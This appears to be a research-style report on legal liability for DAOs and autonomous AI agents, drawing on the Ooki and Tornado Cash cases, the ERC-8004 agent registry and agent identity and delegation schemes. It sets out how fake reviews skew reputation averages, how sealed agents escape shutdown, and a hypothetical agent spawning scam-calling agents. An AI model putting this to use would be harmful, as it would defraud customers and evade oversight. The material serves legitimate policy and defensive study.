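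Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. Anyone who did might have identified themselves as a member, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

When a defendant doesn't appear, an American court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims about liability as true. On that basis, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) found that the DAO had offered illegal trades, acted as an unregistered broker, and failed to check customers' identities. The statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so the DAO was liable. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of the three violations.

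The Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) also banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. Any web host or domain registrar in the United States that received notice of the judgment had to remove the DAO's pages. The judge thought closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The judgment did not delete the contracts from Ethereum.

The ruling shows that a group does not escape a lawsuit merely by having no company, office or named manager. The CFTC (2023) called it precedent-setting and "a wake-up call", but it is a weaker precedent than that suggests because no defendant challenged the evidence. The judge even wrote that the founders had "admitted" to running the service illegally, although their settlement contained no such admission.

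### Tornado Cash and contracts without keys

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched it on Ethereum in 2019. Willett (2024), an appeals judge, explains how it works in *Van Loon v. TREA*. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a smart contract called a pool and receives a password. Later, the user gives the pool the password and withdraws 100 ether to a new address. The ledger shows both transfers but not the link between them. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to its depositor, and the chance falls to one in a thousand if there are a thousand depositors.

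At first, the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable. They then set up a DAO whose token, TORN, let holders vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

Some people still earned money from the system. To withdraw ether to a new address, a user must pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending ether to that address to cover the fee could reveal the link the pool was meant to hide. Third parties called relayers, who never hold the user's money, pay the fee instead and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with a charge of their own. For most of these withdrawals, a separate contract also collects a payment from the relayer for TORN holders who have locked up their tokens to vote.

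Tornado Cash's users included criminals and people with ordinary reasons for privacy. North Korean hackers used the mixer to launder stolen cryptocurrency, which pays for the country's weapons programmes. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without letting Russian hackers trace the gift to him.

### Why the Treasury could not block the pools

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its blacklist. The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including the unchangeable ones, and prohibited Americans from dealing with any of them. Almeida and five other users sued.

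The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable contracts were not property and that OFAC had exceeded its powers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the two main reasons were that nobody can own the contracts and that nobody can prevent others from using them.

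Willett called OFAC's concern about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the 1970s law. The holding protects only contracts that nobody can change, and doesn't protect people who use them to commit crimes. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist in March 2025.

The decision gives developers a reason to give up control of their code even when keeping it would be safer. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that contracts with an upgrade mechanism may still be open to sanctions, while some DAO legislation requires upgradable contracts. Developers who keep the power to fix a flaw or stop a thief may therefore take on a legal risk that they would avoid by locking the code.

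### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

The ruling on property did not settle whether the developers had committed crimes. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Both cases were still open at the end of 2025, so either result may have changed since.

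The pools kept running throughout. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) use this case to distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where the authorities have found the person but that person cannot stop the system. Tornado Cash has only the incapacitation gap, since its developers are well known and one of them received a prison sentence.

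### What connected people to the software

The authorities in both disputes looked for people who had deployed, maintained, profited from or voted on the software, but these connections did not all count equally.

| Connection | Ooki | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed it | Bean and Kistner settled with the CFTC | Courts in two countries convicted developers |
| Could change it | The DAO held the keys, and the court held it liable | Nobody could change the pools, and the sanctions on them failed |
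| Profited from it | Fees helped the CFTC argue that members were personally liable | Relayers and some TORN holders earned fees |
| Voted on it | The CFTC treated voters as members | TORN holders could not vote on the pools |

Control mattered most to how the law treated the software itself. Ooki's token holders could have voted to pause trading and didn't, whereas no vote could have paused Tornado's pools. The founders could still be held responsible for what they had done before giving up control. Bean and Kistner also kept promoting Ooki after the transfer, which made the case against them easier.

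The two rulings are compatible because the Ooki court decided whether a DAO counts as a person, while the Fifth Circuit decided whether Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts count as property.

### The same agent with three kinds of deployer

If an AI agent sets up an unregistered trading service like Ooki's and collects the fees in USDC, its legal position depends heavily on who is behind it.

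If the deployer is known and keeps control, the case resembles bZeroX before the transfer, and a court can fine the deployer and order them to shut the agent down. If the deployer has sealed the key in trusted hardware and can no longer intervene, their position is closer to Bean and Kistner's after the transfer. Under Mersinger's test, they would be liable if they had built the agent to run such a service. If they only told it to make money and the agent came up with the trading service itself, they might lack the knowledge that aiding and abetting requires. The Ooki case offers little guidance on this point because Bean and Kistner knew what they were handing over.

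A case can begin even if the deployer is anonymous. The court could allow the plaintiff to serve the papers through the agent's website, and Hu and Rong note that some courts have let plaintiffs serve anonymous blockchain users by sending a token to their wallets. But the plaintiff can't collect on a judgment against an unknown person unless somebody finds the person or the assets. The court also couldn't treat the deployer alone as an association, because an association needs at least two people.

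If an agent has its own token, the token's holders might also be defendants. On Spore.fun, token holders vote on the traits of an agent's successors. A regulator could argue that these holders, like Ooki's, govern a joint business. The holders could reply that they cannot change an agent that is already running, which makes them more like the holders of TORN.

If nobody can control the agent, both of Hu and Rong's gaps may be present. But the Tornado Cash ruling might protect the agent less than its builders expect, because the Fifth Circuit was considering contracts that anyone may use and nobody can own. An agent's wallet is almost the opposite, since only the agent can use the sealed key and people can normally own the tokens in the wallet. The Treasury would therefore have a better argument for calling the agent's money property, but it would still have to show that a foreign country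 or national had an interest in money that no person could spend. Circle could freeze the USDC more easily, and whoever hosts the agent could switch it off.

### FinCEN's line between users and money transmitters

An agent that only buys things is in a different position from one that runs a trading service. In the United States, businesses that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) classes as money transmitters must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

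FinCEN's 2013 guidance divides people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Users obtain it to buy goods or services. Exchangers run a business that swaps it for ordinary money or other virtual currency. Administrators run a business that issues it and can redeem it. Only exchangers and administrators are money transmitters. Allen and colleagues cite the guidance as a case of American regulation gradually adapting to crypto.

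An agent that holds its own key and buys weather forecasts through x402 looks like a user. If a company held the money for the agent, that company would probably be a money transmitter and would have to identify its customer. With self-custody, no such company is involved, so the whole purchase can take place between parties with no duty to identify anyone. Identity checks apply again when somebody exchanges the USDC for bank money.

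The agent would lose this status if it acted as a money transmitter, accepting money from customers and passing it on to others as a business. It would then not just be buying things for itself, whatever wallet it used. Users still have to obey other laws, including those against fraud and against dealing with sanctioned people.

The guidance also classifies persons, and an agent is not a person, so the user is presumably the operator who benefits from the purchases. If an agent has no operator, it is unclear who the user would be.

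Storm's conviction makes developers' legal position less certain. Tornado's developers could not touch the money in its pools, yet a jury found that Storm had conspired to transmit money without a licence. Companies that supply agents with payment software, including x402 facilitators, therefore cannot assume they are legally safe merely because they never hold the funds.

### Making deployers liable

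Lawmakers could hold whoever launches an agent responsible for what it does. The deployer decides whether to add a spending cap or a way to stop the agent, and is often the only person who could easily have prevented the harm. Holding the deployer liable also avoids the problem Mersinger raised of punishing token holders for a single vote.

The threat of prison is meant to deter developers who have not yet launched anything, so Hu and Rong can't infer that it failed from the fact that the pools kept running after Pertsev was sentenced. The survival of one mixer does not show how many others never appeared.

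A better objection is that liability falls mainly on people who can be found. A careful developer who publishes under their own name bears the full risk, while an anonymous one may bear none. If the penalties are heavy, some developers will hide their identity rather than add safeguards. Hu and Rong similarly point out that the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models on the assumption that they have an identifiable provider, and that these exemptions do not mention pseudonymous developers or agents that pay their own costs.

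### Duties for hosts and other intermediaries

The Ooki judgment instead gave orders to web hosts and domain registrars, an approach that can work even when nobody controls the software. Hu and Rong cite a study by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that the sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its use because intermediaries complied, although the contracts stayed intact. Most users and most agents depend on some company to reach a blockchain.

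Intermediaries cannot easily separate harmful uses from lawful ones. When OFAC listed Tornado Cash, it prohibited Almeida's donation along with North Korea's laundering. A host that rents out trusted hardware has even less information, because it cannot see what the agent inside is doing. If the law made hosts liable for every agent, they would have good reason to turn away any agent they did not recognise.

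The Ooki order was narrower. It named one service and bound a host only after notifying it. The host gets a clear instruction and doesn't have to inspect every customer, though some harm will have happened before a court acts. The order also applied only to services provided in the United States, so an agent might escape a similar order by renting a server elsewhere.

### Making the agent a legal person

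Something with legal personality, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An agent with legal personality could hold its own assets and sign the contract for its own server, which Truth Terminal could not do. A person it harmed would also know whom to sue. A judge ruled that Ooki's holders were a legal entity only after the fact, whereas giving an agent legal personality would settle its status in advance.

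Hu and Rong discuss Arbel and colleagues' (2026) Algorithmic Corporation, a company that humans own and AIs run. Arbel and colleagues chose a company partly because an AI is hard to identify as a single thing, since it can be copied, split or merged. If an agent makes ten copies of itself, it is unclear which copy owes a debt. A company has one name and one set of assets however many copies work for it. Delaware's proposed trial of an "artificial intelligence company" is a similar idea. Such forms may combine registration with limited liability for the people behind the agent.

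Hu and Rong mainly object that a new legal entity gives the court a defendant but no way to shut the agent down. If the agent runs on sealed hardware, fining its human owners may punish people who can no longer change its behaviour. They compare such owners to what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system.

That objection is weaker for owners who chose to seal the agent. A more practical problem is that the company might be unable to pay its creditors. An agent could earn $1 million and send it all to an unregistered wallet. Legal personality helps only if the law also requires the company to keep some money or insurance. Even then, an agent that intends to break the law has little reason to register.

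### Rules built into the network

Hu and Rong prefer a fourth approach for systems that have no responsible party. They argue that ordinary law, which works by telling somebody what to do, fails when nobody is there to listen or the listener can't act. A barrier down the middle of a road, by contrast, stops a car whether or not the driver knows the law. Similarly, a network could limit the resources an agent uses, require it to prove certain facts before it acts, or make it expose a record of its behaviour. The idea comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who named four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes computer code.

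Such rules would also apply to an agent still running after its deployer is gone. But they can block only what the network can detect, which is usually a payment's size rather than its purpose.

The most serious objection is that somebody also has to choose the rules. If a majority of validators can block an agent, they can block a dissident's letter or a donation to Ukraine in the same way. Hu and Rong recognise the danger of unaccountable technical power. They ask for rules that are legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and that don't let one group dominate another. A public blockchain has no obvious institution to guarantee any of this, because its designers deliberately left out an administrator.

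The approach also depends on ordinary law. Hu and Rong describe it as moving the rules upstream, from the agents to the people who build the networks. There are fewer network builders than potential deployers, and many of the builders are known. But a government would still have to persuade or compel them to build in a restriction, and agents can move to a network whose builders refuse.

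## ERC-8004, a register of agents that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for public registers in which agents can list themselves without anyone's approval, and other people or agents can leave reviews. The registers are meant to help customers judge beforehand whether an unfamiliar agent will do the job, since courts and regulators usually act after an agent has caused trouble.

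De Rossi of the wallet maker MetaMask, Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Ellis of Google published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, on 13 August 2025. skills.sh's *erc-8004* (2026) also lists Erik Reppel of Coinbase, who helped to launch x402, as an author. Agents could already exchange tasks through a protocol called A2A, but it relied on both sides trusting each other.

The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By then, more than 10,000 agents had registered on a test network, according to the announcement quoted by Live Bitcoin News. The standard has three registries, each a smart contract with one copy per blockchain:

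- **Identity** gives each agent a number and a link to its description.
- **Reputation** collects reviews, which the standard calls feedback.
- **Validation** records independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a remote attestation.

The designers wanted security to increase with the value at risk, so that a medical diagnosis would have more protection than a pizza order. But in April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry, which was meant for the riskier jobs, as still running only on test networks while developers finished the rules for attestation.

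### One agent from registration to review

Suppose a developer wants to sell weather forecasts through an agent.

1. **Registration.** The developer's wallet sends a transaction to the identity registry. The registry creates a unique token with the next free number and assigns it to the developer's address.
2. **Description.** The developer adds a link to a registration file, which may be on a website or on IPFS. The file gives the agent's name, what it does and where to send requests.
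3. **Hiring.** A customer, possibly another agent, finds the entry in a catalogue, reads the file and any reviews, and sends a request.
4. **Payment.** The customer pays, for example through x402. The register plays no part in this.
5. **Review.** The customer sends the reputation registry a number, such as 87, and can add two tags saying what it measures. The tag "starred", for instance, means a quality rating out of 100.
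6. **Reply.** Anyone can attach a response, for example to show that the customer got a refund. The customer can withdraw the review, but the registry only marks it as withdrawn.

| Record | On the blockchain | Usually only linked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, the owner's address, the address for payments, and the link to the file | Name, description and service addresses |
| Review | The reviewer's address, the number, the tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | Details of the task and proof of payment, if any |
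| Reply | The replier's address and a link | The text of the reply |

Some owners put the whole registration file inside the link, which stores it on the blockchain too. If the file is on an ordinary website instead, the developer can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. The link to a review's file comes with a hash, so readers can detect a change, but the file can still disappear.

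### What a registration proves

To register, a program needs only a private key and enough money for the network fee. An entry therefore proves only that somebody controls the key, not who they are or that an agent exists. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site says the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

The first draft of ERC-8004 tied each agent to a web domain. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant pointed out that a stranger could register a non-existent agent under somebody else's domain. The contract cannot read a website without an oracle, so De Rossi and colleagues left it to users to check the domain.

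*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity, and says that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity on the blockchain. The agent's number is permanent, but the person who profits from the agent can abandon it and register another. The owner can also sell the token with its old reviews attached, so a customer may be reading about work done under a previous owner.

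### The size of the register

On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks.

| Network | Identities | Share | Feedback records | Share | Records per identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 238,206 | 61.6% | 11,705 | 2.2% | 0.05 |
| Base | 40,591 | 10.5% | 418,959 | 79.5% | 10.3 |
| Ethereum | 29,172 | 7.5% | 3,209 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
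| Celo | 9,701 | 2.5% | 27,091 | 5.1% | 2.8 |
| 22 others | 68,995 | 17.8% | 66,306 | 12.6% | 1.0 |

So most identities are on BNB Smart Chain, where reviews are rare, and most reviews are on Base. Jin and colleagues took their counts from a public interface, which seems to miss some records. Researchers who read the blockchains directly had already found 29,444 feedback records on BNB Smart Chain in May, and the registry never deletes records. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the register had more than 550,000 identities by October.

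An identity costs so little to create that these totals are a poor guide to the number of working agents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) explains why simple limits on registration would not help much. Someone can get around a limit per address by spreading registrations over many addresses, and a registrant who passes a check that they are a real person can still register thousands of agents.

### What Xiong and colleagues found

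Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 identities and 155,300 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on network fees and x402 payments.

| Result | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
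| Identities with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

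Most identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and owners who did not add one within a day rarely did later. Nearly half of Ethereum's identities came from 446 transactions that each registered several at once. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but two templates for trading agents accounted for 85% of the usable descriptions.

Some of this concentration probably comes from a platform called Nookplot registering agents for its users. It received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Mass registration does not fully explain the inactivity. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of about 34,000 agents, classed as inactive 98% of those registered in batches and 94% of the rest.

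Little evidence supported the reviews. Xiong and colleagues looked in each linked file for a payment proof or a reference to a particular task, and almost none had either. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent USDC with the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. Others may have paid from a different wallet or used a free service, but readers can't tell from the register.

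To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced where the reviewers' money came from. For each reviewer's address, they found the account that had first sent it coins for network fees, then the account that had first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same account, even if those reviewers were on different networks.

Shared funding does not prove that one person controls a group, because unrelated customers may have got their coins from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but that would not exclude an exchange that paid from an ordinary account. Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged reviewers more cautiously, as members of "candidate coordinated campaigns".

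The reviewers' behaviour also looks much more like automated reviewing than the opinions of separate customers, even if some of the flagged reviewers are independent. Those in the largest groups reviewed many agents in turn, repeating the same scores and tags. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 addresses wrote all 29,444 reviews. One address on Base reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.

Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores. On Base, the median agent whose payments they could trace had received only $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a review.

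### How one review distorts an average

The registry accepts any number up to 10^38, positive or negative, because the designers wanted tags to cover measurements such as revenue and response time as well as ratings. An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer, but the deployed version has neither restriction. It does reject reviews from an agent's owner or operator, though the owner can get around this by using a new wallet.

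Suppose the forecast agent has 10 honest reviews that average 60, and its owner wants an average of 90. The owner can get it by submitting one review with the value 11 × 90 − 10 × 60 = 390. In general, if n reviews average m, one more review with the value (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to t. A competitor could bring the average down from 60 to zero by submitting −600. On Base, either attack costs about a quarter of a cent.

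Even a long record does not protect an agent from a single extreme review. The agent with the most reviews in the study had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to about zero.

Ignoring values outside 0 to 100 makes the attack harder. The owner of the forecast agent would then need 30 false reviews, each scoring 100, to raise its average to 90, which would cost about 8 cents on Base. Most real agents would need fewer. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent rated on a 100-point scale needed only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.

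A median is the middle value when the reviews are sorted by score, so one extreme number barely moves it. But if all 10 honest reviews are below 90, 11 false reviews of 100 are enough to make the median 100. In this example, manipulating the median takes fewer false reviews than manipulating an average limited to valid scores. Changing the formula keeps a single absurd review from distorting the result, but an attacker with many wallets can still manipulate it.

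The numbers also do not always measure the same thing. On Ethereum, reviewers used the tag "review" for both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100, so a 4 could mean very good or terrible. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. Xiong and colleagues propose a list of tags with fixed units and ranges that the contract would enforce.

### The designers' case for raw signals

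The designers expect other projects to decide which reviewers deserve trust, and never intended people to rely on a plain average of everyone's reviews. The ERC-8004 draft says the protocol's contribution is to "make signals public and use the same schema", and warns that Sybil attacks can inflate a fake agent's reputation. The registry's own averaging function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include.

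There are good reasons to avoid a single official score. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant called such a score dangerous because it would encourage monopoly. Another argued that trust depends on who is asking and what the job is. An agent may be reliable for weather data but useless for legal research.

SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives an example of how filtering could work. A monitoring company regularly checks whether agents' servers respond and publishes the results as reviews. A customer who trusts that company can use its reviews and ignore all others. This works well for facts that an outsider can measure. A monitor could confirm that the forecast agent is online, but would find it harder to tell whether the agent cheats its customers.

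Some companies already compute scores from the raw records. QuickNode publishes a score from 0 to 100 that counts only approved tags, excludes values outside that range and includes a separate measure of resistance to Sybil attacks. It also publishes the formula, so anyone can check the result. Agent Veil Protocol, which is building a rival system, warns that a single company that controlled scoring would be a new gatekeeper. The danger is smaller while the records remain public, because competitors can calculate their own scores.

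The reply is a convincing defence of keeping the registry simple, but it does not make the existing reviews more useful. A filter can only remove false reviews, and if the funding test is roughly right, removing the flagged reviews on Base would leave most rated agents with none. A buyer also needs to choose trustworthy reviewers, which is much the same problem as choosing a trustworthy agent.

### Reviews tied to payments

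Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a verifiable event, such as a completed x402 payment. Failing that, the registry could show how many of an agent's reviews have such evidence.

The designers considered requiring payment proofs, but they did not want to tie the standard to one payment system, and some services are free or take payment elsewhere. They made the proofs optional, and almost nobody supplied one.

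A payment proof also shows only that money moved. The forecast agent's owner could use a second wallet to buy a $0.001 forecast from it, get the money back and write a review with a genuine proof. The network fees for the payment and the review would total about half a cent on Base. Giving more weight to larger payments would not help much, since the owner gets those back too. This is a realistic problem, since linked wallets on x402 have already sent each other tens of millions of payments.

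Compulsory proofs would also reveal which suppliers a customer uses. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* argues that a public record of who hires whom shows competitors how an agent works. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A reviewer could use one to leave feedback without linking it to an address.

### Limits per funding cluster

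Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting the influence of each group of reviewers funded from the same source. A thousand wallets funded from one account would then count for no more than a few. The registry would also reject reviews from any wallet in the owner's group, which would stop the owner from using a new wallet to get around the ban on self-review.

This rule would catch the campaigns in the study, whose organisers had no reason to hide their funding. Once the rule exists, an attacker can fund each wallet through a different route. The rule might also restrict honest reviewers, because customers of the same exchange or wallet company could end up sharing one limit. Anonymous reviews would hide the funding trail completely. Xiong and colleagues have not tested the rule against attackers who adapt to it. They suggest verified identities as another way to group wallets, but that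 would make the register less open, since people can now join without giving a name.

### Deposits instead of names

A deposit can hold an agent accountable even if nobody knows who owns the agent. The agent locks up money, called a stake, and loses some or all of it if it misbehaves. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant proposed requiring a stake from every registered agent, so that reputations would be expensive to create and could be destroyed.

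Gatta and colleagues built a mathematical model of when this works. A good reputation brings an agent more business, so it has more future income to lose if it steals, but also more money within reach. Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a month and it earns a 10% fee, or $100. The agent could instead keep all the money and start again under a new identity that costs $50 to set up. That would leave it with $950, which is $850 more than it would earn honestly that month. If it would lose only $300 in fees while rebuilding its reputation, it makes more money by stealing.

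A stake of $600 makes theft unprofitable, because the immediate gain falls to $250, which is less than the $300 in lost fees. In this example, any stake above $550 is enough. The stake must grow with the money the agent handles, or the agent could accept many jobs at once and steal far more than it forfeits.

Stakes also burden honest agents. In this example, an honest agent would have to lock up $600 to earn $100 a month, and Gatta and colleagues show that this cost can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. New agents without savings might be unable to enter the market. These results come from a model, not from observations of real agents.

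Somebody also has to decide whether the agent misbehaved. A commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that a small stake without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses. ERC-8183, a related standard proposed in February 2026, holds the customer's payment in a contract until an evaluator approves the work or orders a refund. This protects the customer from an agent that takes the money and disappears, but both sides still have to trust the evaluator.

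*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that every agent have both a stake and a verified legal owner. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to the victim or an insurance pool. Requiring an owner as well is stricter than requiring only a stake, which may not cover the damage. If an anonymous agent with a $600 stake causes $100,000 of damage, the victims have no one to pursue for the remaining $99,400.

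### AgentValve's limit on losses

AgentValve, a payment protocol by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money false reputations can put at risk. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in dollars, to agents it knows, rather than relying on an overall score for each agent. A payment needs a chain of trust from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose Alice trusts Bob's agent for $50 and Bob's agent trusts a forecast seller for $30. Alice can pay the seller up to $30 through Bob's agent, although she has never dealt with the seller. The contract makes the payment and reserves an equal amount of trust on both links. That trust becomes available again if Alice is satisfied and is permanently lost if she complains.

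The limit depends on the links between honest and dishonest agents. If two honest agents each trust a fraudster for $10, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any time. The fraudster can create 10,000 false identities that trust one another for $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer has to cross one of the two $10 links. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 false identities, and losses stayed within the limit.

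A fraudster could also pose as a buyer and make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes this expensive because the fraudster must first pay honest sellers to get a link to them. If chains can have at most H links, each dollar paid can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of such trust. With a maximum of four links, a fraudster would have to spend at least $100 to destroy $300 of trust.

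AgentValve suits larger purchases better than most x402 payments, because approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices and the average x402 payment is only $0.055. AgentValve also cannot stop honest agents from trusting the wrong seller. A fraudster could serve customers well for months to build up trust and then cheat, the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe.

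Zhang and colleagues also assume a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that are the first to extend trust to others. A new seller pays a fee to get its first link from one of them. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, and if one turns out to be dishonest, the guarantee no longer holds as stated. AgentValve limits the damage from false identities by requiring some trust at the outset, which ERC-8004 was meant to make unnecessary.

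## Tying an agent to a responsible person

An entry in ERC-8004 does not reveal who is behind an agent, and a deposit may cover only part of the damage the agent does. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to link an agent to a person or company that a court can reach. Most of these groups designed their proposals for ordinary websites and banks, where a gatekeeper can ask for proof of the link before doing business with the agent.

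### What an agent ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed IDs that work somewhat like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance history. An agent's ID would refer to one instance, roughly a single chat session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or somebody hijacks one of them.

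An ID combines a unique string with any information that helps others decide how to treat the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the AI system, a list of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it. They would add the user's identity only when the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure. Other designs always include it. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype ID for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, in which a public record links each system to a human operator.

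The deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent for its user, would issue the ID and send it with each request the agent makes. The website or agent receiving the request would check the ID, and auditors or regulators might see it later. Encrypted connections prevent an attacker from changing an ID in transit, and digital signatures prevent an attacker from forging one in the deployer's name. To prevent a genuine ID from being attached to a different agent, the deployer has to bind it to the agent's individual messages. Even if the ID passes every check, the recipient still has to trust that the deployer filled it in honestly.

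Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts several other agents, at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. The police follow the links back to the first agent, and its deployer's logs lead them to the user. The police could often trace the user through internet addresses instead, though more slowly.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the first question after any accident will be "Which AI Did It?" Links between IDs help answer it for copied agents, but only when the deployer can see the copying. A user can break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

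A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), places IDs in a larger set of systems outside the agent. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training a model to behave well is more like giving a driver lessons. One such system, identity binding, confirms who a person is and attaches that identity to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' owners and release them when there is a good reason, much as a car's number plate leads to its owner only through a registry.

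Certification is another such system, in which somebody vouches for an agent, for instance by confirming that a person regularly reviews its actions. Website certification has a discouraging record. The company TRUSTe claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### A chain of signatures from person to task

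An ID identifies an agent but does not show what its user allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add that permission by extending the technology behind the "sign in with Google" buttons on many websites. It relies on an identity provider, a company such as Google that confirms a user's identity to other sites. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight for up to $400:

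1. The traveller logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token that describes the traveller.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps details of its abilities and limits.
3. The traveller signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the first two by their hashes and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the traveller has revoked it.
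4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which checks the signatures and confirms that the booking is within the limits.

If the agent tries to book a $900 flight, the airline can see that the agent doesn't have permission. Without the delegation, the airline would know only that somebody had logged in to the traveller's account.

Limits on an agent work best when they specify resources, such as which accounts, files or websites it can use, because ordinary software can enforce them. An instruction to find "something reasonable" leaves too much to the model's judgment. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into strict rules, which the user then checks. Asking the user to approve each step is another option, if the requests are few enough for people to read.

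A signed delegation also lets the other side check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. Under the law of agency, people can be bound by what their representative only appeared to have authority to do, which protects those who deal with the representative in good faith. It is unclear how this rule applies to software. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

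The main drawback is reduced privacy, because the identity provider can see which services each agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user keeps and can disclose in part. These don't need a central provider, but developers would have to rebuild features that existing login systems have, such as revocation.

### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

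Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping through mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or do. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. For example, a customer might ask an agent to buy a certain type of headphones for up to $120 and then go to bed.

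1. The agent drafts an "open" version of each mandate, which contains the customer's conditions and the agent's own public key. No other agent can use these mandates, because it would lack the matching private key.
2. A trusted screen shows the conditions to the customer, who signs both mandates. Conventional software has to run this screen, since a language model might misstate the conditions.
3. The agent picks a shop, which sends a signed checkout for one pair of headphones at $110.
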